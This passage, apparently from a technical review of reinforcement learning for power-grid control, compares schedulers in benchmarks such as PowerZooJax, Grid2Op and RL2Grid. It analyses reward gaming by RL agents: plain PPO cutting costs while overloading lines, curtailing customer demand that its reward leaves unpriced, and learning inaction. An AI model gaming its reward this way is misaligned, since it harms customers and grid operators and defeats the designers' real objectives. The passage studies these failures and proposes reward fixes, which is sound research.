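At each step the agent decides which plants should run (unit commitment) and sets a preferred output for each. A running plant costs money even at low output (the no-load cost), and starting one costs extra. A plant that has just started or stopped must stay that way for a minimum time, and its output can change only so fast. The simulator enforces these rules, then runs a conventional optimiser that searches for the cheapest outputs from the running plants that meet demand within the line limits. The agent's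 preferences only shift the prices in that calculation, so they should not override a line limit.

The reward is

−0.0001 × (fuel cost + start-up cost + no-load cost)

The simulator records line overloads and reserve shortfalls separately. The overload figure is the sum of the megawatts above the limit on each line. Operators keep spare capacity in case a plant fails or demand jumps, and the running plants must be able to produce 5% more than current demand. The reserve figure is the number of megawatts by which they fall short.

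Pan and colleagues compared four schedulers. Two used PPO, one trained on the reward alone and the other with an adaptive penalty for each violation. The remaining two followed fixed rules. One started the cheapest plants first until they covered demand plus the 5% reserve, and the other left every plant on. The results are averages over 50 test days for each of five runs.

| Scheduler | Operating cost per day | Steps with an overload | Steps short of reserve |
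|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | £1.58M | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| Cheapest-first rule | £2.89M | 12.4% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive-penalty PPO | £3.50M | 5.9% | 0% |
| All plants on | £4.34M | 3.5% | 0% |

Plain PPO earns the best reward by a wide margin, with a cost 45% below that of the cheapest-first rule. However, it performs worst on both limits. No scheduler avoided overloads entirely.

Two stress tests changed the conditions after training. One cut every line's limit to 85% of its normal value, and the other raised demand by 15%.

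| Scheduler | Cost, tighter lines | Overloads, tighter lines | Cost, higher demand | Overloads, higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | £1.57M | 49.3% | £1.82M | 41.2% |
| Cheapest-first rule | £2.89M | 33.7% | £3.31M | 16.8% |
| Adaptive-penalty PPO | £3.50M | 15.6% | £3.78M | 8.9% |
| All plants on | £4.34M | 5.0% | £4.68M | 7.5% |

The adaptive-penalty agent kept its reserve in both tests, but it overloaded lines almost three times as often when their limits were tightened. It had trained against the original limits, and training did not reward it for staying well below them. Leaving every plant on was safer for the lines in both tests but cost much more.

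### How plain PPO undercuts the cheapest-first rule

Plain PPO's overloads are too small to explain its savings on their own, although overloading a line does save money in the two-plant example. Summed over all lines and half hours, the overloads average about 248 megawatts per day, or 124 megawatt-hours. Plain PPO saves £1.31 million a day compared with the cheapest-first rule. If the overloads alone explained this, each megawatt-hour of overload would have to save over £10,000, far more than any plausible difference in price between two plants.

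Most of the saving therefore probably comes from the choice of which plants run. The two fixed rules use the same optimiser to set outputs and differ only in which plants they start, yet the rule that keeps every plant on costs £1.45 million a day more.

Some of plain PPO's saving may be legitimate. A cheapest-first rule can choose badly if it ranks plants by fuel price alone, and Pan and colleagues do not explain how theirs treats other costs. Suppose plant X charges £20 per megawatt-hour and has a no-load cost of £3,000 an hour, while plant Y charges £25 per megawatt-hour and has a no-load cost of £500 an hour. Supplying 100 megawatts for an hour costs £5,000 from X and £3,000 from Y. Ranking by fuel price alone would favour X, but an agent trained on the whole bill can learn to pick Y without breaking any limit.

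The rest of the saving may come from running too few plants, or plants in the wrong places. With fewer plants on, the optimiser has fewer places to shift generation when a line reaches its limit. If so, the overloads are a by-product of running fewer plants, and the agent has no reason to pay for an extra plant that would prevent them. Pan and colleagues do not break the bill down into fuel, start-up and no-load costs, so it is unknown how much of the saving comes from better scheduling and how much from missing plants.

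### What happens when the optimiser cannot meet every limit

Alternatively, the agent may have found a gap in the simulator. The optimiser works in rounds. In each round it chooses outputs that add up exactly to demand, compares them with the limits on plants and lines, and adjusts its internal prices so that the next round comes closer to satisfying the limits. It stops after 200 rounds. If the running plants can meet demand within every limit, the rounds should settle on a schedule that does so. Otherwise they never settle, and the simulator has to use a schedule that breaks at least one limit. The recorded overloads presumably arise this way, or because 200 rounds were too few, since the published equations include nothing that lets a line exceed its limit.

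Too little generation is a more serious problem. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and the agent has left only 80 megawatts of capacity running. The outputs must add up to 100, so either the simulator credits the plants with 20 megawatts they cannot generate, or 20 megawatts of demand goes unserved. The paper does not specify which. The task does not count unserved demand separately, and the reward does not penalize it. The problem would appear only as a reserve shortfall of 25 megawatts, the gap between the 80 available and the 105 the rule requires.

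If this happens often, some of plain PPO's low cost comes from power that no plant generated or that no customer received. The reserve figures suggest that this explains only a small part of the 45% cost gap. A shortage of running capacity always counts as a reserve shortfall, so it can affect at most 7.3% of plain PPO's steps. Even if those steps cost nothing, the total cost would fall by only about 7%, or somewhat more if they came at times of high demand. This bound does not cover steps where enough capacity is running but cannot raise its output quickly enough. A log of generation minus demand at each step would show how often the two differ and by how much.

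### Whether plain PPO is gaming its reward

Neither failed training nor impossible limits explains the overloads well. If training had failed, more of it should have helped, but when Pan and colleagues tested the agents at intervals over the 20 million training steps, plain PPO's overloads and reserve shortfalls became more common as its costs fell. The limits could usually be met, since the same grid had overloads in only 3.5% of steps with all plants on. Plain PPO therefore overloaded a line in at least 32% of steps when a different schedule would have avoided it.

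The written reward was therefore at fault, since it leaves out part of what the designers wanted. PowerZooJax's documentation, *TSO* (transmission system operator), describes the aim as minimising generation cost subject to thermal limits, but plain PPO trained on cost alone. Its penalty weight of zero is below any positive shadow price, so the reward favours ignoring the limits.

Pan and colleagues left the penalty out on purpose, to have an unconstrained agent to compare the others with, so the result is better described as a controlled demonstration than as an accident. A designer could still easily leave it out by mistake. The simulator contains an optimiser with the line limits built in, so a designer could reasonably assume that the agent needs no penalty for overloads. The agent gets around this safeguard by choosing which plants the optimiser can use.

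An operator might not reject the policy on these figures alone, but averages are a poor guide to the danger of an overload. PJM's software by default accepts an overload on an internal line when relief would cost more than $2,000 per megawatt-hour. At close to that price, plain PPO's average overloads would cost far less than it saves. On its worst days, however, the total overload is more than ten times its average, and on a real grid an overloaded line may disconnect and push its flow onto neighbouring lines. Pan and colleagues describe no such rule in their simulator, so an overload there has no later consequences. The recorded cost also leaves out the damage from a plant failure, which is when the missing reserve would matter most.

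### How an adaptive penalty works

For an adaptive penalty, the designer sets a step size η and a budget b, the amount of violation to allow per episode. Training then repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average violation per episode, C.
2. Update the weight λ using the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − b)).
3. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the violation.

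Taking the maximum keeps the weight from becoming negative. In the version of PPO that Marchesini and colleagues describe, the agent also trains a network for each limit to predict future violations, just as the usual network predicts future reward. The method is also called Lagrangian, after the mathematical technique that combines an objective and its constraints into one expression.

Pan and colleagues used a budget of 0 and a step size of 0.005 in the transmission task. Suppose the weight is 0.30 and the latest batch averages 20 megawatts of overload per day. The new weight is

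0.30 + 0.005 × (20 − 0) = 0.40

If the next batch averages 8 megawatts of overload, the weight rises again, to 0.44. With a budget of 10 megawatts, it would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.39. Because the reward is scaled down by a factor of 10,000, a weight of 0.40 is equivalent to £4,000 for each megawatt of overload in a half-hour step, assuming overloads enter the calculation in megawatts.

Measured violations cannot be negative, so with a budget of 0, C − b is never below zero and the weight can only rise or stay the same. Every remaining overload, however small, raises the penalty for the next one. The method will then incur almost any cost to remove the last few megawatts of overload.

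The results fit this. The adaptive-penalty agent cut the average overload from 248 megawatts a day under plain PPO to 1.8, a reduction of more than 99%. The share of steps with an overload fell less, from 35.5% to 5.9%, because that measure counts every overload equally, whatever its size. When the adaptive-penalty agent overloaded lines, the excess averaged about 0.6 megawatts per affected step, compared with about 15 for plain PPO. Errors that small could come from an imprecise policy, or from an optimiser that stops after 200 rounds.

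The improvement cost £1.92 million a day, or about £15,600 for each megawatt-hour of overload removed, although the money also bought a full reserve. An operator would probably want to know how much a small non-zero budget would save, but Pan and colleagues report only the zero budget for this task.

The adaptive-penalty agent cost £0.61 million a day more than the cheapest-first rule. Some of the extra cost pays for safer lines and a full reserve, but some may reflect slower learning. Compared with plain PPO, the agent trained with a learning rate six times lower, less random exploration and a different software implementation.

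Reserve was the easier limit to meet. Pan and colleagues expected it to be hard because shortfalls are rare and come in bursts, which gives an agent few examples to learn from. The adaptive-penalty agent had no shortfalls at any checkpoint during training or in any of the three tests. This is probably because the agent controls reserve directly by starting another plant, whereas line overloads depend on where the plants and demand are and how the optimiser handles them.

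### Where adaptive penalties did not help

The adaptive penalty does not work in every task, even within PowerZooJax. In its two distribution-network tasks, agents trained with an adaptive penalty did worse on both the objective and the voltage limits than PPO agents without one. The most direct counterexample is the 14-substation grid of Marchesini and colleagues, where constrained agents overloaded lines more severely than unconstrained ones.

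Those experiments used two constraints in separate runs. The first adds 1 to the violation count when generation falls short of demand and another 1 when part of the grid separates from the rest. The second adds 1 at every step for each overloaded line and each line the simulator has disconnected to protect it. Both counts cover a month-long episode.

The March 2025 version of the paper is inconsistent about the budgets. The main text sets the blackout budget to 0 and leaves the overload budget unspecified. In the appendix, the caption of the cost curves gives a budget of 0 for overloads and 50 for blackouts. The hyperparameter list gives the same two values but labels them with the symbol used elsewhere in the paper for the penalty weight.

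The labels in the appendix are probably swapped. An episode ends at the first blackout, so the blackout count can never exceed 2, and a budget of 50 would have no effect. A budget of 50 makes more sense for overloads, but it is still strict, because a single line that the simulator disconnects and nobody reconnects uses up the month's allowance in 50 steps, just over four hours. If the labels are correct, the overload runs had a budget of 0, so the weight could never fall, and the blackout runs had no working constraint.

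Several differences between the two benchmarks could explain why the method worked in one and failed in the other. The PowerZooJax agent can comply simply by starting more plants, and leaving them all on prevents nearly all overloads. The agents on the 14-substation grid could only choose among 50 switching actions, and in some states none of these may relieve the overloaded line. When a policy cannot get within its budget, the penalty weight keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the rest of the reward, including the part that teaches the agent to keep the grid running.

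The agents also had different discount factors. Marchesini and colleagues used 0.9, so a violation 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% of an immediate one, and an overload a few hours after the action that led to it barely affects training. Pan and colleagues used 0.995, so a violation at the end of the 48-step day still counts for 79% of one at the start.

Neither team ran an experiment that separates these explanations. One such experiment would let the agents on the 14-substation grid redispatch plants under the same overload constraint. The benchmark allows this combination, but Marchesini and colleagues tested the constraints only on switching.

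## Unpriced curtailment in demand response

The transmission agent in PowerZooJax overloaded lines because its reward left out the line limits. In the benchmark's distribution task, the agent can curtail demand, which means ordering customers to use less electricity. Its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

### Why cutting demand lowers losses

Power lines lose energy as heat, and the loss grows with the square of the current. Distribution feeders are usually shaped like trees, with power entering at a substation and flowing out along the branches. Cutting demand at one point reduces the current on every line between that point and the substation, which lowers the total loss, unless the feeder has enough solar power to send some back to the substation. In that case, cutting demand can increase the current.

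Suppose a line's loss is 0.01 times the square of its flow, with both measured in megawatts. The line carries 3 megawatts in a peak hour and 1 megawatt in a quiet hour.

| Choice | Peak flow | Quiet flow | Energy delivered | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 MW | 1 MW | 4 MWh | 0.10 MWh |
| Shift 1 MWh to the quiet hour | 2 MW | 2 MW | 4 MWh | 0.08 MWh |
| Curtail 1 MWh at the peak | 2 MW | 1 MW | 3 MWh | 0.05 MWh |
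| Cut everyone off | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MWh | 0 MWh |

Shifting demand lowers network losses because it evens out the flow. Curtailing the same amount lowers them more because that energy is never transmitted. A reward that counts only losses therefore gives curtailment the best score.

### What the distribution agent did

The task by Pan and colleagues uses a standard test feeder with 33 buses and real demand data from the Australian distributor Ausgrid. Six of the buses have flexible loads. Every half hour for a day, the agent sets two fractions for each of them: how much demand to curtail and how much to postpone, each up to a cap. The feeder must supply postponed demand within two hours, while curtailed energy is lost for good. The reward is

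−(total line losses in megawatts)

The simulator separately counts the buses with voltages outside 0.94 to 1.06 per unit. The results below again average 50 test days for each of five runs. The droop rule is a simple controller that adjusts each flexible load according to the voltage at its bus.

| Method | Losses per day | Buses outside the voltage band, per step | Demand curtailed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
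| PPO | 1.94 MWh | 0.0003 | About 17 MWh |
| Adaptive-penalty PPO | 2.41 MWh | 0.017 | Substantially less than PPO |
| Droop rule | 2.86 MWh | 0.070 | Well below 1 MWh |
| No control | 2.89 MWh | 0.207 | 0 |

PPO cut losses by a third and also postponed about 11 megawatt-hours of demand a day. Pan and colleagues do not compare the postponed demand with the savings, but dividing one by the other gives about 18 megawatt-hours postponed for each megawatt-hour of loss avoided.

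The voltage improvement is a real benefit. Without control, about ten violations occur per day, counting each bus in each half hour, compared with about one every two months under PPO. This was a by-product, since PPO's reward does not include voltage. On a feeder with no generation of its own, voltage falls with distance from the substation, and it falls less when the lines carry less power. In describing the task, Pan and colleagues expect lower losses to push voltages towards the edges of the band, but in their results losses and voltages both improved.

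### Whether this is gaming

Pan and colleagues present the result as loss reduction and do not call it gaming. Their stated goal is to reduce losses while keeping voltages inside the band, and PPO did both.

Failed training does not explain the curtailment, since PPO had the lowest losses of all the methods tested. Losses rise with demand at every load and in every half hour, so the best policy under this reward is to curtail all six loads to their caps all day, whatever the state of the grid. The published totals do not show how close PPO came to this degenerate policy.

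The voltage limits required some action, but apparently not this much. The droop rule removed two thirds of the violations while curtailing and shifting well below 1 megawatt-hour each. Removing the rest may take more, but it is unlikely to take 17 times as much. An optimal power flow calculation could show how much is needed.

The remaining explanation is a misspecified reward. Whether PPO gamed the reward depends on whether the designers cared about the demand it refused. They call the task demand response and let the agent postpone demand, an option that would have little purpose if refusing customers did no harm. If the true objective puts even a small value on serving customers, PPO's policy meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. For example, if each megawatt-hour refused is as bad as a tenth of a megawatt-hour lost, PPO loses the equivalent of about 3.6 megawatt-hours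 a day, against less than 3 for the droop rule.

### What price would reverse the choice

The simplest repair is to charge for curtailed demand:

reward = −losses − c × curtailed demand

PPO reduced losses by 0.955 megawatt-hours and curtailed about 17 megawatt-hours of demand, so its policy scores worse than doing nothing once c exceeds about 0.056. If energy costs £80 per megawatt-hour, this saving is worth £76 a day, and the operator loses money if it pays customers more than about £4.50 for each megawatt-hour curtailed.

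This estimate is rough. Some of the saving came from postponing demand, so the break-even c for curtailment alone is lower. But an agent retrained with c slightly above 0.056 would still curtail where the saving exceeds the penalty, such as at the far end of the feeder during the evening peak. To stop the agent from ever curtailing to reduce losses, c has to exceed the largest saving per megawatt-hour curtailed at any load in any half hour, just as a linear penalty has to exceed the highest shadow price. Setting c to 1, which treats a megawatt-hour refused like a megawatt-hour lost, would almost certainly be enough.

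A price on curtailment would also undo much of the voltage improvement, since the agent would have less reason to reduce the flows. The designer would have to add a voltage penalty as well, and the agent would then curtail when doing so reduced that penalty by more than the price of curtailment.

### Why the adaptive penalty did worse on both measures

The adaptive-penalty agent curtailed and postponed less than plain PPO but had about 50 times as many voltage violations. Pan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of feedback. Once violations become rare, there is little information for adjusting the penalty weight, and training settles on a cautious policy that does little to the loads.

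The adaptive-penalty agent's result was a training failure. Plain PPO's policy has lower losses and fewer violations, so it would score higher than the adaptive-penalty agent's policy at any penalty weight. Training should have moved towards plain PPO's policy, because curtailing demand reduced both losses and violations.

A fourth learned agent, Sauté PPO, helps narrow down the cause. It receives its remaining allowance of violations as an extra input and trains with ordinary PPO. It shares much of its software with the adaptive-penalty agent, yet it almost matched plain PPO, with losses of 1.94 megawatt-hours and 0.003 violations per step. The adaptive penalty itself is therefore probably the cause. Its step size was 250 times smaller than in the transmission task, so the penalty weight may have risen too slowly to have much effect. That would not explain why the agent missed available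 reductions in losses, which its reward encouraged at every step.

Agents do not always make heavy use of an unpriced action, either. In PowerZooJax's task with twelve cooperating agents, four flexible loads can also curtail demand, and the reward again counts losses. The PPO agents cut losses by only 3.8%, mainly by adjusting reactive power. They may have found it hard to learn what each agent's actions contributed to the shared reward.

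### A reward that prices curtailment

Wolf, Böttcher and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Curative Curtailment with Partial Measurement Availability*, trained an agent for the opposite problem, in which local generation and new loads overload a low-voltage grid. Curative curtailment means reducing power to clear a violation that is already there. The team used the layout of a real grid in northern Germany with synthetic demand and generation. The agent could measure and control only 7% of the connection points. Its reward is

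−min(V/s + L, 1) if any limit is broken, and 1 − C/s otherwise

V is the largest deviation from the voltage band, L is the largest relative overload, and C is the average power curtailed per controllable generator. The scale s is the average range over which the generators can be adjusted, multiplied by a factor λ greater than 1.

This is a version of the Replacement reward, in which cost counts only when every limit holds. With λ = 1.1, for example, a state that meets every limit scores 1 with no curtailment, 0.55 with half of the available power curtailed, and 0.09 with all of it curtailed. Any state with a violation scores below zero. The agent therefore scores highest by curtailing just enough to clear any violation.

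Of 20,453 test situations, 7,041 had a violation. The agent resolved 99.7% of them and curtailed too little in the remaining 22. It curtailed more than a conventional optimal power flow solver, and the excess grew with the amount of adjustable power. It also intervened without a violation in 25% more cases than the solver did, although by very small amounts.

This excess is not gaming, because the solver's answers would score higher under the same reward. Part of the gap comes from poor learning and part from missing information, since the solver had data for every point on the grid. An agent with data for only 7% of the grid has good reason to leave a margin, and this reward penalizes the margin only slightly. In the illustration, with half of the power already curtailed, curtailing another 1% lowers the reward by about 0.009, while a slight violation lowers it by about 0.55. The extra curtailment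 raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a violation by more than 1.7 percentage points. An operator who considers that too cautious could reduce the penalty for small violations relative to curtailment.

### The revised reward of 2026

Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, continued this work with a new reward that counts curtailment of both generation and demand:

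−ν(√(V/0.2) + √L) if any limit is broken, and 1 − √(share of maximum curtailment)/λ otherwise

The researchers set the two weights with a random search of 20 training runs, picking the best run based on the remaining violations and the total power curtailed. For the main data set, this gave ν = 0.77 and λ = 1.14.

Unlike a quadratic penalty, a square-root penalty is steepest near zero, so an overload of 1% already adds a penalty of 0.077. The first 1% of maximum curtailment adds 0.088, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.006. This should discourage needless small interventions, but a wide safety margin adds very little penalty when the grid needs a lot of curtailment anyway.

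The team also added a separate classifier, and the agent acts only when the classifier detects a violation. With accurate measurements, the combined system cut the total size of violations by 98.9% and the number of cases with a violation from 726 to 60. It curtailed less than twice as much power as the solver. A version without the classifier curtailed more and still left violations in 176 cases, partly because it acted when nothing was wrong and did too little when violations were large. The classifier may not explain all of this difference. Hoppe and colleagues describe the two versions as trained for the same number of steps, but the settings they list are 500,000 steps with the classifier and 200,000 without it.

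Curtailing less sometimes left more violations unresolved. The system curtailed less and left 301 cases unresolved when the team trained it on a grid model with errors in the line data. Runs with other random seeds either curtailed more and left fewer violations or curtailed less and left more.

### Wind and solar power in other simulators

The reward in *Gym-ANM* (2021), a simulator of small distribution networks, subtracts energy lost in the lines, net energy that flows into batteries, and curtailed renewable energy. A megawatt-hour of curtailed wind counts the same as a megawatt-hour lost as heat, so c = 1 in the notation above. The paper compares the curtailment penalty to a fee that the network company might pay the generator's owner. Overloads and voltage violations carry a separate weight of 1,000.

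At that price, curtailing wind just to reduce line losses is very unlikely to be worthwhile. Storing the energy is usually better, because a battery returns most of it. With 90% efficiency in each direction, storing a megawatt-hour and using it later loses 0.19 megawatt-hours, while curtailing it loses the full megawatt-hour.

Some curtailment is still necessary in the simulator's example network, because demand on windy nights is so low that the wind farm would overheat the lines at full output. An agent that curtails wind on those nights is making the right trade-off, so the amount curtailed is evidence of a fault only if it exceeds what a good controller would need.

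Two later papers, *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Energy Consumption in Smart Grid Systems* (2026), use the same three loss terms. The 2026 paper lowers the weight on violations to 100 but leaves the penalty for curtailment unchanged, so avoiding a given violation justifies only a tenth as much curtailed energy as before.

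The 2022 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network created conditions that could lead to over-curtailment. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid with less than 3% fossil generation and a baseline PPO agent for entrants to build on. The trained part of the agent could only curtail 42 renewable generators and operate seven batteries. Its training reward depended only on how long the grid survived, so the agent was not penalized for curtailing wind and solar power. The competition's score did penalize changes in production, but it penalized blackouts far more.

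Serré and colleagues report scores but not how much energy the agent curtailed, so it is unknown whether it curtailed too much. They did have to cap the size of each action, because agents tended to change many generators at once and end the episode by breaking the simulator's rules. Of the thresholds they tried, the agent scored best when it acted only once a line reached 99% of its limit.

The redispatch and curtailment tasks of Marchesini and colleagues offer little evidence either way. PPO kept the 14-substation grid running for only 17% of the month, and the larger grids for 8% to 25%. Agents that fail this early have a more basic problem than wasted wind power, and Marchesini and colleagues report survival rates rather than curtailed energy.

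### Charging for demand cuts, and deciding who bears them

In demand response, the price can be the payment that customers receive. *MARL-iDR* (2023) trains an agent that offers households money to use less. The agent's reward is

−(ρ × demand above the target + (1 − ρ) × payments to households)

The agent gains no reward from further curtailment once demand is below the target. The weight ρ sets the trade-off between reaching the target and limiting curtailment, so a ρ close to 1 would again leave curtailment almost unpenalized.

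*Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses incentive payments. On a test day with three households, its agent mostly offered them when total demand neared the capacity limit, and peak load fell from 11.89 to 7.60 kilowatts. Mean load also fell, from 6.46 to 5.34 kilowatts, so a fair amount of consumption seems to have been cut rather than shifted to other times, although the paper describes the effect as mainly shifting.

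Even a well-chosen penalty on total curtailment does not account for which customers are curtailed. If PowerZooJax penalized every megawatt-hour of curtailed demand equally, the agent would tend to curtail the same two customers every evening. Their flexible loads sit at the far ends of long branches, where a cut reduces the load on the greatest length of line. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes a penalty that rises more steeply with each consecutive period of curtailment, and an optional hard limit.

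*Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (2024) addresses the same problem for rooftop solar. The agent sets each inverter's reactive power, which can cause curtailment because the inverter's capacity is limited. An inverter rated at 5 kilovolt-amperes that supplies 3 kilovars of reactive power can deliver only 4 kilowatts of solar power. One term in the reward penalises large actions, to prevent too much curtailment, and another penalises curtailing one customer more than the average.

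## Inaction in congestion management

The distribution agent in PowerZooJax overused an action that its reward did not penalise. On transmission grids, designers also have to watch for the opposite fault, in which an agent does nothing while a line approaches overload. This is harder to recognise because doing nothing is often the best way to manage congestion, the operators' term for power flows at or near line limits.

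### Grid2Op and the competitions

Much of the evidence comes from Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. At each five-minute step, an agent may switch, redispatch, curtail, use batteries if the grid has any, or do nothing. By default, it can change at most one substation and switch one line per step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. When the simulator disconnects a line after a prolonged overload, the agent cannot reconnect it for ten steps. The episode ends when a customer or a plant loses its connection to the grid.

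RTE's first Learning to Run a Power Network competition, in 2019, used a grid of 14 substations and allowed only switching. Later editions used grids of 36 and 118 substations and added planned maintenance, redispatch and an opponent program that disconnects lines without warning. In *Scalable Power Network Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Paletti (2022) criticizes such contests for encouraging throw-away models tuned to one environment, but values them as a common benchmark.

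From 2020 the organisers scored entries between −100 and 100, using an agent that never acts as the baseline. That agent scores 0 however long its grid lasts. An immediate blackout scores −100, finishing the scenario safely scores 80, and only an ideal agent that also minimises energy losses reaches 100.

Van der Sar and colleagues measured how long that is on the 14-substation grid, in four-week episodes. Their PPO agents and their greedy agent, which simulates one step ahead to pick the best switch, acted only when a line exceeded 95% of its limit.

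| Agent | Steps survived, no attacks | Steps with an overload, no attacks | Steps survived, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20.9% | 0.185% | 1.9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0.014% | 9.0% |
| PPO, trained without attacks | 87.3% | 0.008% | 4.7% |
| PPO, trained with attacks | 57.9% | 0.041% | 5.7% |

Without attacks, the do-nothing agent failed in every episode, after almost six days on average. The greedy agent completed every episode using the same grid and switches. Never acting is therefore a bad policy on this grid, even though it appears to work for most of the first week.

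### Why an agent might learn to do nothing

Those six quiet days are one reason, because an agent that learns from such episodes sees well over a thousand consecutive steps in which no action was needed before the few steps at the end that decide the outcome.

Switching is also easy to get wrong. Disconnecting a line pushes its flow onto others, and the waiting periods stop the agent from undoing a mistake immediately. Van der Sar and colleagues advise against interfering with a safe grid because doing so tends to make it less stable. There may also be few useful switches. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2021 agent that completed 96.5% of its week-long scenarios on a 14-substation grid by rearranging only three substations. However, most switching actions scored well when Marchesini and colleagues ranked them for RL2Grid by how long the grid survived with each.

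Redispatch has a different drawback. It lowers the agent's reward immediately, but its benefit comes later. Suppose a line will overload in ten steps and cause a blackout unless a plant lowers its output by 20 megawatts. The plant can change its output by only 2 megawatts per step, so the agent has to start now. Each megawatt of redispatch lowers the reward by 0.001 per step, and the blackout lowers it by 5. The totals below ignore discounting.

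| Choice | Cost of redispatch | Blackout | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower output in all ten steps | 0.11 | No | −0.11 |
| Lower output for five steps, then hold | 0.08 | Yes | −5.08 |
| Do nothing | 0 | Yes | −5.00 |

The full sequence scores best by a wide margin, but an untrained agent rarely makes ten correct moves in a row. Its results are usually closer to the middle row, which scores slightly worse than doing nothing, so training by small adjustments pushes it towards inaction. Raising the blackout penalty to 50 would not change this, because both failing choices would lose another 45 and the gap of 0.08 between them would remain.

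An idle agent in this example has failed to learn. It would be gaming its reward only if the blackout penalty were below 0.11, since doing nothing would then score highest.

### RL2Grid's weights and its redispatch agents

The reward in RL2Grid, which combines survival, line margins and costs, contains the same trade-off:

R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost

The survival term lies between 0 and 1, the overload term between −1 and 1, and the cost term between −1 and 0. Marchesini and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each weight and kept the values that performed best.

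| Weight | Switching tasks | Redispatch tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, α | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overload, β | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cost, η | 0.3 | 0.6 |

For redispatch, the search ended on the smallest survival weight and the largest cost weight available. An agent on an almost unloaded grid could earn at most 0.4 in a step, while a step at the top of the cost scale would subtract 0.6. Ordinary redispatch presumably costs far less, but the paper gives no typical values, so it is unclear how strongly the cost term discourages action.

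The redispatch agents did badly with all three algorithms. The table shows the share of the month for which they kept the grid running.

| Grid | PPO | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 17% | 1% | 6% |
| 36 substations, with attacks | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 118 substations | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| 118 substations, with attacks and batteries | 25% | 8% | 7% |

RL2Grid has no do-nothing baseline, but a later benchmark by an overlapping team, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), includes one. It divides the same grids among several cooperating agents. On the 14-substation grid, the do-nothing agent survived 18% of the month. The PPO redispatch agent's 17% is consistent with doing nothing, but also with redispatching to no effect. SAC and TD3 failed much sooner than the do-nothing agent, so their actions must have harmed the grid.

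The cost weight may not be the main reason for PPO's result. It was chosen in a search for the best performance, and a lower weight would presumably have been chosen if cost were the main obstacle, though all the settings may have been poor. The discount factor of 0.9 may also have contributed, since it reduces a benefit ten steps away to about a third of its value.

For redispatch, MARL2Grid-TR dropped the cost term altogether. The reward at each step is

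1 − average loading of the connected lines

and the team reports that it made learning easier. On the 118-substation grid, now with episodes of one week, a single PPO agent survived 67% of the time and a group of cooperating PPO agents 58%. The do-nothing agent managed 29%, and a fixed rule that only reconnects lines managed 34%. The new reward cannot take all the credit for the improvement on RL2Grid, because the agents also had shorter episodes, automatic reconnection and a rule that kept them idle while every line was below a safety threshold.

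The new reward does not penalize redispatch, just as the distribution reward in PowerZooJax did not penalize curtailment, so an agent gains from any change in plant output that lowers the average loading even slightly. MARL2Grid-TR reports survival but not how much power the agents redispatched. Some of the extra survival may have required more redispatch than any operator would accept.

### Rules that enforce inaction

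In most successful agents, the designers set the rule for when to stay idle, instead of the agent learning it. Under this rule, called an activation threshold, the agent does nothing until the loading of some line exceeds a set percentage of its limit. One of the two winners of the 2019 competition introduced the idea, and according to van der Sar and colleagues, every later competition entry they reviewed adopted it.

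In RL2Grid's switching results, such a rule can help a lot on a small grid but solves little on a large one. The table gives PPO's survival rate with no rule, with a rule that keeps the agent idle below 95%, and with a rule that also restores the grid's original layout during quiet periods.

| Grid | No rule | Idle below 95% | Idle and restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
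| 36 substations, with attacks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with attacks and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

On the 14-substation grid, PPO without the rule lost a quarter of the month, largely because it acted when it should have waited. The rule helped on the larger grids, but the agents still had no good response once a line reached 95%. Restoring the original layout helped more on these grids, probably because a large grid gives an agent many more ways to drift into a poor layout.

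Van der Sar and colleagues varied the threshold on the 14-substation grid. Each agent in the table below used the same threshold in training and testing, and was tested on episodes without attacks.

| Threshold | Steps survived, trained without attacks | Steps survived, trained with attacks | Different substation layouts used, trained without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 77 |
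| 90% | 68.4% | 22.8% | 43 |
| 95% | 87.3% | 57.9% | 28 |
| 99% | 97.1% | 81.0% | 14 |

The agent did better the longer it had to wait before acting. With a threshold of 80%, the attack-trained agent survived about a fifth as long as the agent that never acts. Agents with a low threshold get through fewer episodes in the same number of decisions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with equal training time, but the 80% agent still did not catch up.

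Waiting until a line reaches 99% of its limit is prudent only in the simulator. Real operators have to keep the grid secure even if any single component fails, so they may have to act while every line is well below its limit. The ordinary version of this test grid has no such failures, so an agent loses nothing by leaving no margin. The researchers expected earlier intervention to do better when an opponent was disconnecting lines, but the highest threshold still did best. The best agent survived only 7% of the episode, however, so none of them is a good model for handling failures.

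The same kind of idle rule that helped a single agent seems to have prevented a group from learning. In MARL2Grid-TR, three agents jointly controlled the 14-substation grid by switching lines and substations. By the end of training, the cooperating PPO agents survived about 84% of an episode without the rule, but only about 20%, close to the do-nothing figure, with a rule that kept them idle when line loading was below 90%. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues suggest that the agents need several coordinated changes to relieve a line, and that the rule gives them too few chances to discover any.

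### Telling prudence from a degenerate policy

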